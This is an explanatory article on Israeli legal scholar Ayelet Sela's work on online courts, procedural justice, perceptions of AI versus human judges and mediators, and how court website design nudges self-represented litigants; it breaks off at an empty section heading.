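# Ayelet Sela: Online Courts, Procedural Justice and AI in Dispute Resolution

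## Ayelet Sela's career and the main ideas of her field

Ayelet Sela is an Israeli legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University who studies how courts and other bodies resolve disputes online. Her main concern is whether digital procedures are fair to self-represented litigants, people who take part in a court case without a lawyer. Her field, online dispute resolution (ODR), uses digital tools and online procedures to negotiate, mediate, arbitrate or adjudicate disputes. A mediator helps the two sides reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator decides for them, much as a judge would, but outside the courts. ODR developed in the 1990s to handle disputes between strangers on the early web. It has since led to the online court, a publicly run court or tribunal where the parties can take a case from filing to final outcome on a digital platform.

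### Education, posts and award

Sela studied law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 2003 to 2007 and completed Amirim, the university's interdisciplinary honors program. She clerked for Justice Eliezer Rivlin of the Israeli Supreme Court and worked at the Ministry of Justice. There, according to the Judicial Conflict Resolution project's *Dr. Ayelet Sela, Researcher*, she developed and applied methods for systematically evaluating state attorneys. Bar-Ilan University's *About Dr. Ayelet Sela* places both jobs before her academic career but doesn't give years.

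Sela studied at Stanford Law School for a master's degree (JSM) from 2008 to 2009 and a research doctorate (JSD) from 2009 to 2014, according to her Bar-Ilan University research profile. During those years she held fellowships at two Stanford centers whose subjects are combined in ODR: the Gould Center, which works on negotiation and dispute resolution, and CodeX, which works on computing applied to law.

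She returned to Israel as a postdoctoral fellow at Bar-Ilan, where she coordinated the socio-legal research of the Judicial Conflict Resolution project, funded by the European Research Council. Sela, Nourit Zimerman and Michal Alberstein, Sela's postdoctoral supervisor, published courtroom observations of how judges promote settlements.

Old profiles of Sela remain online beside new ones, so her titles since then need dates. In December 2017, the blog notice *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Graham, 2017) called her a postdoctoral fellow. By 2019 she was a lecturer in Bar-Ilan's law faculty, a rank the university translates as assistant professor, and she still held it when Bar-Ilan University's page *Dr. Ayelet Sela* was last updated in August 2022. While a lecturer, she also spent a sabbatical at Stanford Law School as Civil Justice and Innovation Fellow of the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal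 Profession.

Today she is a senior lecturer, a position Bar-Ilan calls "tenured professor" on one page and "associate professor" on another. She heads the faculty's Law, Data and AI Lab, which promotes research and teaching on law and technology, including the use of AI tools in legal research. Stanford Law School lists her as a non-resident fellow of the Rhode Center. She wrote a 2025 chapter on AI in American courthouses with David Freeman Engstrom and the center's Natalie Knowlton. Her Bar-Ilan homepage also lists publications in Hebrew, including a study of Israel's online administrative tribunals (2025) and an observational study of remote detention hearings during the Covid-19 pandemic (2026).

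Sela's documented role in the professional networks of ODR is as a fellow of the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution, the American body where much of the field originated. Its other fellows include Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay, and Shannon Salter of Canada. Sela has also been a guest on the podcast of the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution, a nonprofit that works on open standards for the field.

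Her best-known prize came from the International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), which encourages companies to consider alternatives to litigation. The CPR Institute's *2018 Annual Award Winners* lists Sela and S.I. Strong as the two winners for outstanding professional article. Sela won for "Can Computers Be Fair?", an experiment on whether disputants judge a process differently when they believe the neutral third party is software rather than a person.

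### From eBay to the courts

The early internet had little need for online dispute resolution (ODR). Until 1992 the National Science Foundation, which then managed the network, banned commercial use, and the mostly academic and military users settled their few disputes informally. In *ODR*, a history written in 2011, the National Center's founder, Ethan Katsh, dates the change to around 1994, when it became clear that a commercial internet would not be harmonious. Katsh and other early advocates observed that dispute resolution consists of communicating and processing information, which networked computers can do, although most people at the time assumed that it required a meeting in person. The first law review articles, the first conference and the first significant projects followed in 1996.

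In March 1999, at eBay's request, Katsh's center at the University of Massachusetts ran a pilot to mediate disputes between buyers and sellers, with a link on eBay's website. About 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. A human mediator worked through them by email but could not keep up with the demand. In Judiciary UK's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, Katsh recalls that the team stopped a little early because the load was overwhelming.

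eBay first contracted the work out to a start-up, SquareTrade, and some years later took it over. By the time of Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, a presentation by the company's director of ODR, eBay and PayPal had more than 60 million disputes a year, and software alone resolved 90 percent of them. The system led users through a fixed sequence. A buyer filed a complaint over several screens, buyer and seller then communicated through the platform, and a case that stayed open could go up to the company for review. Katsh guesses that the 200 disputes of 1999 took more human effort than the 60 million.

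Both numbers circulate widely in the ODR literature, including Sela's articles, and both come from eBay or from people who worked for it. The 90 percent figure refers to cases closed without an eBay employee stepping in, though many of those cases still involved a buyer and a seller answering each other. It does not measure whether either side found the process fair.

eBay had hardly any alternative to ODR, because the sums were small, buyer and seller often lived far apart, and no ordinary court could have taken on the caseload. Courts adopted ODR later and for other reasons. Sela (2019), in *e-Nudging Justice*, lists heavy caseloads, high costs, complicated procedure and large numbers of litigants without lawyers. Courts hoped to improve access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to assert their rights and obtain a fair resolution of legal problems. The designers of court systems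 borrowed from eBay the idea of a self-guided procedure that takes an inexperienced user through a case step by step. Some eBay staff also moved into court ODR, including Rule, who left eBay and PayPal in 2011 and became one of the first to bring ODR into American state and local courts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019).

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, is one result of this borrowing. As Sela described it in 2019, it heard small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars and certain property disputes. People considering a claim start with the Solution Explorer, an automated questionnaire that helps diagnose the problem and presents legal information and possible courses of action. Those who then file a case can negotiate with the other side through free-text messages on the platform, and the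 two sides need not be online at the same time. If they fail to agree, a staff mediator tries to help, and if mediation fails, a tribunal member decides. By December 2018, people had used the Solution Explorer more than 50,000 times, and the tribunal had processed nearly 9,000 disputes.

A trial is the last resort in such a sequence, as it is in other systems. At the Traffic Penalty Tribunal in England and Wales, where motorists appeal against penalties, 76 percent of appeals in the tribunal's 2016 report ended with a written electronic decision and no hearing. 16 percent involved a telephone hearing, and only 8 percent a hearing in person.

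Sela reports critics' arguments that online procedure may deter some people from bringing claims, that it may make it harder for a judge to assess whether a witness is credible, and that it erodes the public hearing, where citizens can watch justice at work. Online procedure also carries the usual risks of digital platforms to privacy, security and identity checks. Supporters answer that the existing system already shuts out people who cannot afford a lawyer or a day at the courthouse. Figures on volume and speed cannot settle this argument, since a tribunal could process thousands of cases quickly and still treat the people in them badly.

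### What procedural justice means

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process that leads to a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. A tenant who loses a claim for the return of a deposit may think the judgment is wrong but still accept that the judge heard her out.

In *e-Nudging Justice*, Sela breaks the idea into four parts, drawing on a line of research that runs from the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker in 1975 through Tom Tyler's work in the 1980s:

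- **Participation:** the person has an opportunity to take an effective part in the process.
- **Unbiased treatment:** the decision-maker deals with the person fairly and without favoring a side.
- **Respect:** the person receives respectful and dignified treatment.
- **Explanation:** the person gets information about the process and the reasons for it.

Moving a case online can affect each of these differently. An online court probably has the best chance of improving on a courthouse in explanation, because it can put guidance right next to the question a litigant has to answer. But in a survey by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, nearly a third of respondents said the tribunal's process was not easy to understand or use, though Sela calls the results otherwise fairly positive. Participation is at greater risk, because a form with fixed options may have no place for the fact a litigant considers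 decisive.

A court should care how its procedure feels to litigants, partly because that feeling has consequences. Studies that Sela cites link procedural justice to their satisfaction, to how legitimate they consider the institution, and to their long-term commitment to the result. That commitment matters more to a court than to a shopping site, because many court cases end in settlements that the parties then have to honor.

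Researchers usually measure procedural justice with questionnaires about people's experience, and Sela developed one for ODR. These questionnaires measure perceived fairness, so a courteous procedure with a hidden bias could score well.

### Transposed, restructured and automated processes

The email mediation of 1999 and eBay's later software both count as ODR, though they have little in common except being online. If users considered only one of them fair, an average across ODR systems would hide the difference. To separate such cases, Sela's *The effect of online technologies on dispute resolution system design* (2017) classifies ODR systems by type of dispute, method of resolution, setting, technology, provider and process design. It then distinguishes three effects that technology has had on process design. Her 2019 article applies the scheme to courts.

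A transposed process moves an interaction online and leaves the rest much as it was. A clear example is a hearing by video link, which the English courts were piloting in 2018. The judge and the parties do what they would have done in a courtroom, but it is an open question what is lost when they are no longer in the same room.

In a restructured process, the technology changes how people supply and exchange information. The English service for civil money claims uses a series of web forms to help claimants formulate a claim, file it and upload evidence. The forms do part of the work a lawyer would once have done in turning a client's story into a legal claim. Claimants made more than 51,000 claims through the service between March 2018 and February 2019, though Sela points out that this figure doesn't show how many cases were resolved.

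Automated processes use algorithms either to assist the disputants and the third party or to replace the third party. In eBay's system, software replaces a mediator on a large scale. The Solution Explorer in British Columbia has a more limited role, since it helps people understand a problem but does not make decisions.

In 2017, Sela used a broader category, "novelty", which also included models with no offline counterpart, such as crowdsourced juries of internet users. In 2019, she narrowed it to "automated" for courts because those other models had no current use there.

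She calls the division a rough one, and real systems do combine its categories. The Civil Resolution Tribunal uses an automated questionnaire, a negotiation much like an ordinary exchange of letters, and then a human adjudicator. A litigant who leaves satisfied or angry may be reacting to any of these. To find out which, a researcher has to change one element at a time and keep the rest the same, for instance by replacing text with video, or by telling some participants that the mediator is a person and others that it is a program.

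## Do people find online and automated proceedings fair?

Most experiments find that people consider a human decision-maker fairer than a machine, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of case and on what else the procedure offers. There is much less evidence from people involved in real cases. Sela has contributed two experiments and, more recently, studies of actual proceedings in Israel.

### Text or video

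In *Streamlining Justice*, Sela (2016) proposed a model online court for disputes between government agencies and people without lawyers, and tested how the medium of communication affected these litigants' experience of procedural justice. The judge and litigant exchanged messages asynchronously, and each could use text or video regardless of which the other used.

The judge's medium had a consistent effect on litigants' experience, whether the litigants typed or recorded video. Video messages from the judge combined with text from the litigant worked best. This arrangement did better than two-way text, the most common design in ODR at the time, and two-way video, which many people favored in theory.

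Two-way video did not feel the fairest, so a richer medium does not by itself make a procedure feel fairer. Apparently something about appearing on video worked against the litigants. A plausible explanation is that a video from the judge shows a face and carries a tone of voice, which signal attention, while typing lets a nervous person draft and revise. A comparison of media can't confirm this explanation by itself.

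The result is weak evidence about the live video hearings that many courts adopted later, because Sela tested messages, and litigants on a live call lose the chance to prepare each answer. A court designer can learn the direction of the effect from the article's abstract, but not its size or the number of participants.

### Person or software

For the prize-winning "Can Computers Be Fair?" (2018), Sela used an e-commerce dispute and varied whether it went to mediation or arbitration. Sela also told some participants that the neutral third party was a person and others that it was software.

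Whether the process is mediation or arbitration matters because a disputant can turn down a mediator's proposal but not an arbitrator's decision. A disputant might accept a program as mediator but object to the same program as arbitrator, and an experiment that tested only one method would miss this difference.

In a later article, Sela described the second variable as the "perceived agency" of the program. The experiment tested how people's beliefs about who decides affect their ratings. If participants who think they are dealing with a person give higher ratings than those who think they are dealing with a program, the belief explains the difference. The experiment cannot show whether real software would have understood the dispute, treated both sides alike or reached a sensible outcome. To find that out, a researcher would have to let a real program handle cases and compare its work with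 that of people.

This has the advantage that the findings don't depend on how good software was in 2018. But they still reflect what people thought of software then, and those opinions have probably shifted now that so many people talk to chatbots.

The abstract mentions the comparison but doesn't report which group gave the higher ratings or how many people took part. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review research on attitudes to AI in law in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, and cite Sela's experiment to support the point that people's preferences depend on how much authority the third party has over the outcome. So the choice between mediation and arbitration probably affected the ratings, but the review doesn't give the direction or size of the effect.

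In a more recent experiment, reported by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, Eike Schneiders and colleagues asked lay people how willing they were to act on legal advice from a lawyer or from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the LLM's advice. When they knew that a human lawyer had written the advice, they relied more on the human. This suggests that labeling the source can reverse a study's finding about whose advice people prefer.

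### Human judges and AI judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examined how fair people find human and algorithmic judges. In two experiments, a large sample of people in the United States read short scenarios about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The scenarios varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand the reasons for it.

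Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges, a difference that Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so participants evidently saw some value in a hearing even before a machine. Interpretable decisions also narrowed the gap. When the AI judge offered a hearing and the human judge did not, participants rated the two about equally fair, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting."

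This offsetting is a weaker result than it may sound, because it comes from comparing a machine that offers a hearing with a human judge who does not. A court that can afford hearings before a human judge would presumably still be rated fairer if it held them. The finding matters most where people get no hearing now, as in the many appeals that the Traffic Penalty Tribunal decides in writing.

Chen and colleagues also explored why people consider a human fairer than an algorithm, using an exploratory mediation analysis. This statistical method, unrelated to mediation between disputants, estimates how much of an effect each of several beliefs explains. According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the drop in fairness ratings when an algorithm replaced a human, while beliefs about voice, the opportunity to tell one's side of the story, accounted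 for only 2 percent.

This may surprise readers of the procedural justice literature, which treats participation as one of the main ingredients of fairness. The findings are compatible, though. Being heard made any proceeding seem fairer, but participants saw little difference between a person and a machine in that respect. They had more doubt that the machine would get the case right. (The review's main text cites the 29 percent as a reason why people appreciate algorithms, which turns the result around. In these experiments, accuracy was a reason to prefer the human.)

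Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink or disappear where there is statistical evidence that algorithms are more accurate. That seems right for bail, where a court can later check whether a released defendant came back for trial. It is harder to see how it would work for a dispute about whether a landlord acted reasonably, because there is no known correct answer to check the decision against.

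Vignette experiments are also limited because participants read about somebody else's case. None of the participants here had paid a filing fee or stood to lose a deposit. People who have just lost a case decided by a machine may be less tolerant of automated decisions than people who only imagine losing one.

Chen and colleagues discuss the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication gives the affected party a special form of participation: presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor. If machines cannot respond to reasons, then on Fuller's account a machine that "hears" a litigant isn't adjudicating, however satisfied the litigant may be. Whether today's AI responds to reasons in the relevant sense is a disputed philosophical question that ratings of perceived fairness cannot settle, even if they are perfectly accurate.

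Other studies in the review by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy suggest that the preference for humans depends on context. In one study of bail hearings, people rated an algorithm as less fair and legitimate than either a human decision-maker or a risk assessment based on guidelines. In another study, on courts, people viewed algorithms more favorably than humans in the early stages of a case and less favorably in the later ones. The complexity of the decision also matters, for example whether a divorce case concerns money or mental issues.

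Dispute resolution professionals seem to support online procedures more than automated ones, so approval of online courts shouldn't be read as approval of AI judges. Kathrin Eidenmueller and colleagues asked people who work in the field to rate proposals for reform. An online platform for communicating with the court and the other parties scored an average of 3.94, and online filing and case management scored 3.89. Using AI to assist with case handling and decisions scored 2.18, which the review describes as weak opposition.

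### Sternlight's objections and the replies

Jean Sternlight, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thinks the early advocates' view of dispute resolution as information processing leaves out too much. In *Pouring a Little Psychological Cold Water on Online Dispute Resolution* (2020), Sternlight argues that a rational exchange of information will probably not be enough to resolve disputes well, because so much depends on the psychology of the people involved. In the short term, at least, Sternlight expects humans to be better than technology at showing empathy, building rapport and trust, and persuading people to rethink strongly felt beliefs.

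Sternlight also considers the term ODR too broad to be useful. Shack (2019), in *The Psychological Complications of Resolving Disputes Online*, remarks that Sternlight never states which meaning she has in mind, which makes it hard to know how widely her psychological objection applies. The objection is clearly strong against a software arbitrator, but weaker against the arrangement that did best in Sela's 2016 experiment, in which a human judge appears on video and the litigant communicates by text.

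According to Harvard Law School's *Yale Law School's Seminar in Private Law* (2016), the procedural justice researcher Tom Tyler considered ODR appropriate for problems of social coordination and for clearing up misunderstandings. He did not think it good for deeper conflicts in a relationship, where important interests or values are at stake beyond ending the dispute. By that distinction, ODR would suit a dispute over a late parcel but not a custody fight. If Tyler is right, Sela's 2018 experiment used a dispute of the kind better suited to ODR, and courts should be careful about applying its results to families or to tenants facing eviction.

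The ODR industry has not disputed criticism of ODR much. *Listening to Concerns About ODR*, a post from Tyler Technologies, which sells ODR software, welcomes constructive criticism and tells designers to pay attention to articles like Sternlight's. The post concedes that fairness is a serious question but offers no evidence either way.

Better replies come from tests of LLMs, most of them later than Sternlight's article. In a 2024 test described by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, Jinzhe Tan and colleagues compared an LLM with human mediators. In 62 percent of cases, evaluators judged the LLM's choice of how to intervene to be at least as good as the human's. For the wording of the messages, the figure was 84 percent. The criteria included neutrality and awareness of empathy, so the test is relevant to the skills that Sternlight considers human strengths.

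Both percentages count ties in the LLM's favor, and the evaluators were not expert mediators. Judging a message as an outsider also differs from receiving it during a dispute. A study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation because the participants who disagreed were also the judges. Groups divided over contentious issues preferred AI-written statements of their common ground to those written by trained humans, and their views moved closer together. But they were debating public questions and had nothing to lose.

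The newest test of AI arbitrators in the review measures technical performance. "We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It", a January 2025 paper by Jack Kieffaber and colleagues, reports that an AI arbitration model invented no facts or sources and gave no incomplete answers. The title suggests that the authors have an interest in the outcome. A fair process requires reliable output, but the test does not show how the losing party would feel about the process.

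None of this would probably embarrass Sternlight, because she called her view an instinct, admitted it might be wrong and asked for empirical tests. She also wondered whether holographic mediators might one day build better rapport than many humans do. After the pandemic pushed lawyers online, she and Jennifer Robbennolt studied the psychology of remote dispute resolution in more detail, according to the UNLV William S. Boyd School of Law.

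### Two field trials that failed

Testing is harder in a working court than in an experiment with scenarios. In *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2023) wanted to randomly assign cases to proceed with or without ODR, so that the two groups would be otherwise alike. They could not arrange this in either of their two trials, so they randomized encouragement to use ODR instead. In one trial, some people received extra information about an ODR platform on their citation, the official notice of an alleged offense. In the other, some people received a postcard encouraging them to use the platform.

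This is a reasonable fallback, but it works only if the postcard leads more people to use ODR. Researchers can then compare everyone who got a postcard with everyone who didn't, and attribute a difference in outcomes to the extra use. In the postcard trial, the cards did not increase use of the platform. Another trial enrolled a single participant in several months before the researchers closed it.

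Where ODR was available in the postcard trial, encouragements led more people to resolve their traffic citations, whether or not they used the platform. The effect was much larger than earlier studies of similar encouragements would suggest. Danser and colleagues suspect that reminders and ODR reinforce each other, but they could not randomize the availability of ODR, so this remains a hypothesis to test in another trial.

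The two trials weaken the confident claims for ODR, but neither shows that it is unfair or that it doesn't work. Danser and colleagues are unsure whether ODR increases access to justice, reduces the risk of procedural error or saves judges' time, and they think the answer probably depends on how each platform works.

The trials also show a weakness in the courts' own satisfaction surveys. In February 2019, the English courts service reported that nine out of ten users of its online money claims service were satisfied or very satisfied. Sela pointed out that the figure was hard to interpret because the service had not published its questions or criteria. Even with good questions, a survey of users leaves out people who saw the website and gave up, or who never visited it. If very few people use a platform, those who do may be unusually comfortable with computers, and their approval would be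 weak evidence of what everyone else would think of it.

Sela's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher assigns people to a procedure instead of letting them choose it. But it is difficult to give volunteers in an experiment as much to lose as real litigants have. Other researchers have studied real disputants. Martin Gramatikov and Laura Klaming examined how divorcing men and women rated an online mediation procedure, and Marc Mason and Avrom Sherr evaluated a pilot of online mediation for small claims. As of 2019, however, Sela counted only a few empirical studies of how ODR design affects the process, and most measured perceptions instead of behavior.

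### Online tribunals and remote hearings in Israel

Sela's recent work in Israel deals with proceedings in which the parties had something at stake. Bar-Ilan University's *Publications* lists a 66-page 2022 evaluation of the appeals committee for Covid-19 grants that helped businesses cover their fixed costs. Sela wrote it with Orna Rabinovich-Einy, Sivan Shachar and others. These appeals set a private party against the government, as in Sela's 2016 model court, although businesses may get professional help more easily than individuals.

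Shachar, Rabinovich-Einy and Sela followed it in 2025 with an article on Israel's online administrative tribunals. According to the English summary in the University of Haifa's *Online Justice Systems*, various tribunals are moving their proceedings entirely online, from the start of a case to a decision or settlement. The article asks how the move affects four of the tribunals' aims: professionalism, accessibility, efficiency and fairness. This is a more demanding test than a satisfaction survey because the aims can conflict.

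The article includes empirical findings from a first case study, but the summary doesn't include the tribunal's name or any figures. The tribunal is probably the Covid-19 grants committee, because the same three researchers had evaluated it.

Sela's 2026 study with Hadar Dancig-Rosenberg concerns detention hearings, in which a judge decides whether a suspect stays in custody. Israeli courts held such hearings remotely during the pandemic, and the study's Hebrew title refers to the right to be present "through the screen." Detainees have far more to lose than small-claims litigants, and they gain little from the convenience of an online procedure, which can spare a litigant a day off work. A remote hearing can also make it harder to consult a lawyer privately or to challenge a witness. Research on remote criminal proceedings has so far produced mixed results on how they affect outcomes and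 people's sense of justice.

Sela and Dancig-Rosenberg observed the hearings, a method Sela had already used to study how judges promote settlements. Observers can record whether a detainee speaks, whether the judge addresses him directly and whether the connection fails, without relying on his memory or his feelings about the outcome. But they cannot observe whether he thought the hearing was fair. These hearings are also hard to compare with ordinary ones, because the pandemic that made suspects appear on screen also changed how police, lawyers and courts worked.

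## How the design of an online court steers the people who use it

Someone who brings a small claim in an online court may spend most of the case dealing with web pages, such as a questionnaire, a claim form or a box for a settlement offer, whereas a suspect in a remote hearing still speaks to a judge. In *e-Nudging Justice* (2019), Sela asks how the design of these web pages affects what litigants do.

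### The argument

Sela takes the idea of choice architecture from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Choice architecture is the way a form, screen or shelf presents options, which influences what people choose. A nudge is any feature of that presentation that changes behavior predictably without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. In a classic example, a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level but still sells the rest.

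The argument starts from the premise that no way of presenting options is neutral. Some option has to come first in a list, and which one does can affect what people choose, even if the designer gave the order no thought. So a court can't avoid influencing people just by deciding not to nudge them.

Sela then argues that people without lawyers are especially easy to influence. Thaler and Sunstein expect nudges to work best on decisions that are difficult and rare, bring no prompt feedback, and involve terms people struggle to understand. The decisions in most people's only lawsuit fit this description, and an online court divides the lawsuit into many small steps, some of which have legal consequences. Reading on a screen probably makes people even easier to influence. In research that Sela cites, people paid less attention to instructions online than on paper, and non-lawyers processed information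 from legal websites less fully than lawyers did.

An online shop may design its pages to sell more, but a court must be impartial and respect litigants' self-determination. For Sela, following the mediation scholar Nancy Welsh, self-determination means that litigants consent freely, take an active part, identify their own interests, help create the options for settlement and control the final outcome. A page that made defendants more likely to give up a good defense would fall short of these duties, even if nobody intended that effect.

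Sela concludes that designers must test how their pages affect litigants, and that they should aim for informed, deliberate decisions rather than any particular choice. An online court cannot avoid steering people, because every page does so. Her position seems to be that a court may influence how carefully people decide, but should leave the decision itself to them. Sunstein defends nudges that help people find their way or strengthen their ability to choose on similar grounds. Critics reply that nudging people, even with good intentions, fails to respect their authority over their own choices.

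This position is hard to keep when the court itself would benefit from one of the options. Settlements save judges' time, and the law professor David Larson had already asked whether ODR programs guide parties toward settling regardless of what they want. In February 2019, the head of the English courts service reported growing support among judges for making mediation in smaller claims "opt out" instead of "opt in," so that a litigant who does nothing goes to mediation.

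### Defaults, anchors and crowded screens

An opt-out rule is an example of a default, the option that takes effect unless a person changes it. Defaults are powerful partly because people tend to stick with what is already in place. A payment app that adds a tip unless the customer removes it probably collects more tips. In the same way, a box that a court ticks in advance could influence which remedy or type of hearing a person chooses. Sela accepts that a court may have good reasons for a default, but suggests making users aware of it.

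People who don't know what something is worth tend to stay close to whatever figure they are shown, an effect called anchoring. On a slider for entering a sum of money, the two end points and the initial position can all act as anchors. For example, if a slider for settlement offers started at half the amount claimed, offers might cluster around half even though nobody had recommended it.

People who face too many options tend to choose badly or give up, which psychologists call choice overload, so giving litigants more options may not give them more self-determination. In a study of American retirement plans, participation fell by roughly 2 percent for every ten investment funds added to the menu. A court could sort its options into groups of fewer than five and let litigants choose step by step. But the grouping can also change what people pick, so it needs testing too.

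Position on the screen also matters. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues asked people to choose a snack under time pressure and tracked their eye movements. In a grid of three rows and three columns, people usually looked at the center first, and they were 60 percent more likely to choose the snack there, whatever it was. They chose their favorite 91 percent of the time when it was in the center, but found it only about 30 percent of the time when the snack they liked least was there.

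Sela applies this finding to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. Its Solution Explorer asked people with a small claim to describe their dispute by choosing from two rows of tiles, where each tile was a category of legal problem. Suppose a customer has not paid a claimant in full for work. The accurate tile is "buying and selling goods and services," but "loans and debts" is closer to the center, and the claimant may pick that instead. Since the answers determine what the Solution Explorer displays next, the claimant could then read about the wrong kind of problem.

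The example is plausible, but Sela offers it only as a possibility and has no figures on how many claimants choose the wrong tile. The wording could also explain the mistake, because most people would call an unpaid bill a debt. The tribunal could test this by swapping the two tiles for half its users. If those users chose "loans and debts" just as often, the tribunal would need clearer labels rather than a new layout. Claimants also have more time than the people choosing snacks, although Sela thinks a streamlined series of screens encourages them to click through quickly.

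### Can a court website be too easy to use?

Sela suggests that making a legal website effortless to use, as designers usually try to do, may lead people to decide without thinking. On one page of the English money claims service, a defendant chose among three responses to a claim. The titles of the responses were in bold black type, the explanations in light gray and the help text in light blue. Sela wants the service to test whether defendants read the titles and skip the explanations.

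Sela's discussion of fonts shows how uncertain the evidence is. Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) gave people trick questions with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a typical one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Of the people who read the questions in clear black type, 90 percent made at least one error, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in small, pale gray type. Alter and colleagues thought the less legible type made people reflect.

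Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) later analyzed 17 studies and found no evidence that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning. Sela reports both this result and the earlier finding of a benefit. She adds that people in the later studies spent longer on questions in a harder-to-read font, which might give them more time to reflect.

That is a weak basis for designing a court form, because people may spend the extra time just making out the letters. Small, pale type would also exclude litigants with poor eyesight. The font theory is also hard to reconcile with Sela's worry about the English page, because if gray type made people think harder, defendants would read the gray explanations most carefully.

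Savannah Wei Shi and colleagues tracked the eyes of people choosing a computer and found that they compared features more when the models were shown side by side than in a vertical list. Sela suggests that a court could use this layout for rival settlement offers, or for the choice between a video and an in-person hearing. This seems a more promising way to slow people down than a difficult font, because it makes the comparison easier without making the words harder to read.

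The tribunal's own survey suggests that its website was more often too hard to use than too easy. Although 81 percent of respondents felt they were treated fairly, nearly a quarter said the tribunal had not given them information that prepared them for the process. But a survey would probably miss people who decided too quickly, because they may not realize it.

### Testing court websites on real litigants

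Most of the evidence in *e-Nudging Justice* comes from shoppers, savers, students and laboratory volunteers. Sela acknowledges that it may not apply to litigants and calls for experiments in online courts. A court would randomly assign litigants to different versions of a page and compare the results, much as companies do in A/B tests.

Sela proposes measuring both what litigants do and how they feel about it. The behavioral measures include:

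- how much legal information people open, and how relevant their own statements are;
- the number and type of procedural errors;
- how long each step takes, and how many people abandon the process;
- which procedural options they use or waive;
- how the case ends, what remedy it brings, and whether the litigant proposed, accepted or amended any settlement.

A questionnaire would measure perceived fairness. Sela also wants researchers to compare results by age, gender, education and familiarity with computers, because an average could hide harm to one group.

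Some of these measures are ambiguous on their own. A litigant who spends ten minutes on a page may be thinking or may be lost, and one who abandons a claim may have learned that it was hopeless. A fall in errors is easier to interpret, if someone can establish the right answer. For the tribunal's tiles, a lawyer could do this by reading the full claim and checking the category.

Random assignment raises an ethical problem because a court that gives litigants different pages treats them unequally. Sela draws on Michelle Meyer, who writes about the ethics of companies experimenting on their customers. The traditional defense is equipoise, which means that experts as a group do not know which version is better, so nobody knowingly gives a litigant the worse one. Sela adds that the risk should be minimal and that litigants should be the ones who benefit from the results.

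Equipoise is a good defense of a trial that changes the order of some tiles. A trial of a default that might lead some people to give up a hearing would be much harder to defend, even if the experts were evenly divided. But litigants are exposed to untested designs even when courts refuse to run trials, because the tribunal and the English service already change their websites, and a change that goes out to everyone at once can do harm that no one detects. Courts that won't randomize can at least record each change and compare behavior before and after it, which Sela recommends as a second method. This is less reliable, since something else may have changed in the same month.

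So far, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned real litigants to different versions of an online court's pages. In their two field trials, Danser and colleagues tried to measure the effect of using ODR at all and did not compare designs.

The closest later experiment, *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), was a laboratory study in which researchers in New Zealand asked laypeople and lawyers to explain the same legal problem in a mock online court. Retired judges then rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The laypeople's claims were worse overall, though some were very good and some of the lawyers' were poor. Laypeople more often left out legally important details and were confused about when a company is responsible. Some lawyers wrote claims so complicated that they would have cost too much to pursue.

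The experiment did not vary the portal's design, so it doesn't test Sela's argument. It suggests that layout is only part of the problem, because claimants would not learn from a better arrangement of tiles that the company, not its employee, may be the one to sue. Sela's trials could also use its method, with judges rating claims from two versions of a form without knowing which version produced them.

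Litigants may have to decide whether to take part in online dispute resolution (ODR) before they reach any form. RSI, an American nonprofit that studies dispute resolution in courts, evaluated one court's ODR program and found that this decision was not always informed, because some parties lacked information about the program or had serious misconceptions about it. RSI recommended explaining the program in language that people with low literacy can understand.

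### Pages that adapt to the user

If people respond differently to the same page, a court could show each person a different version. Companies already adapt their websites to individual users, sometimes to exploit customers' weaknesses. In 2019, Sela wrote that personalizing an online court's procedure or outcomes "warrants utmost caution," because courts must respect due process, equality and neutrality. She left open whether adapting only how the pages look might be less controversial.

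In *Diversity by Design* (2021), Sela develops that possibility into a proposal for online courts that adapt their interface to each user's attributes. The proposal relies on research linking demographic attributes to how usable and attractive people find a website. She expects such adaptation to increase litigants' confidence and trust, and to help them take in information, deliberate and communicate their decisions. The article is more hopeful than her 2019 position but doesn't completely reverse it, since it also discusses whether such adaptation is desirable and ethical.

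Sela described some of the research behind the idea in 2019. In a large study by Katharina Reinecke and Krzysztof Gajos, people over 40 found visually complex websites 60 percent more appealing than people under 20 did. Participants from Mexico and Chile favored websites twice as complex as those that Russians preferred. The study measured which pages people liked, but a litigant may like a page and still misunderstand it. And if a court chose designs by age, a 70-year-old who prefers simple pages would get a complex one.

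If colors and layout influence decisions, as Sela argues, adapting them to each user doesn't make them harmless. A landlord and a tenant in the same case could get pages that steer them toward different decisions, and neither would know. Letting users choose the appearance themselves, one of the options Sela mentioned in 2019, would avoid much of this problem. The court would then not have to guess their tastes from personal data, although the two sides might still end up with different pages.

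### Privacy and autonomy in online mediation

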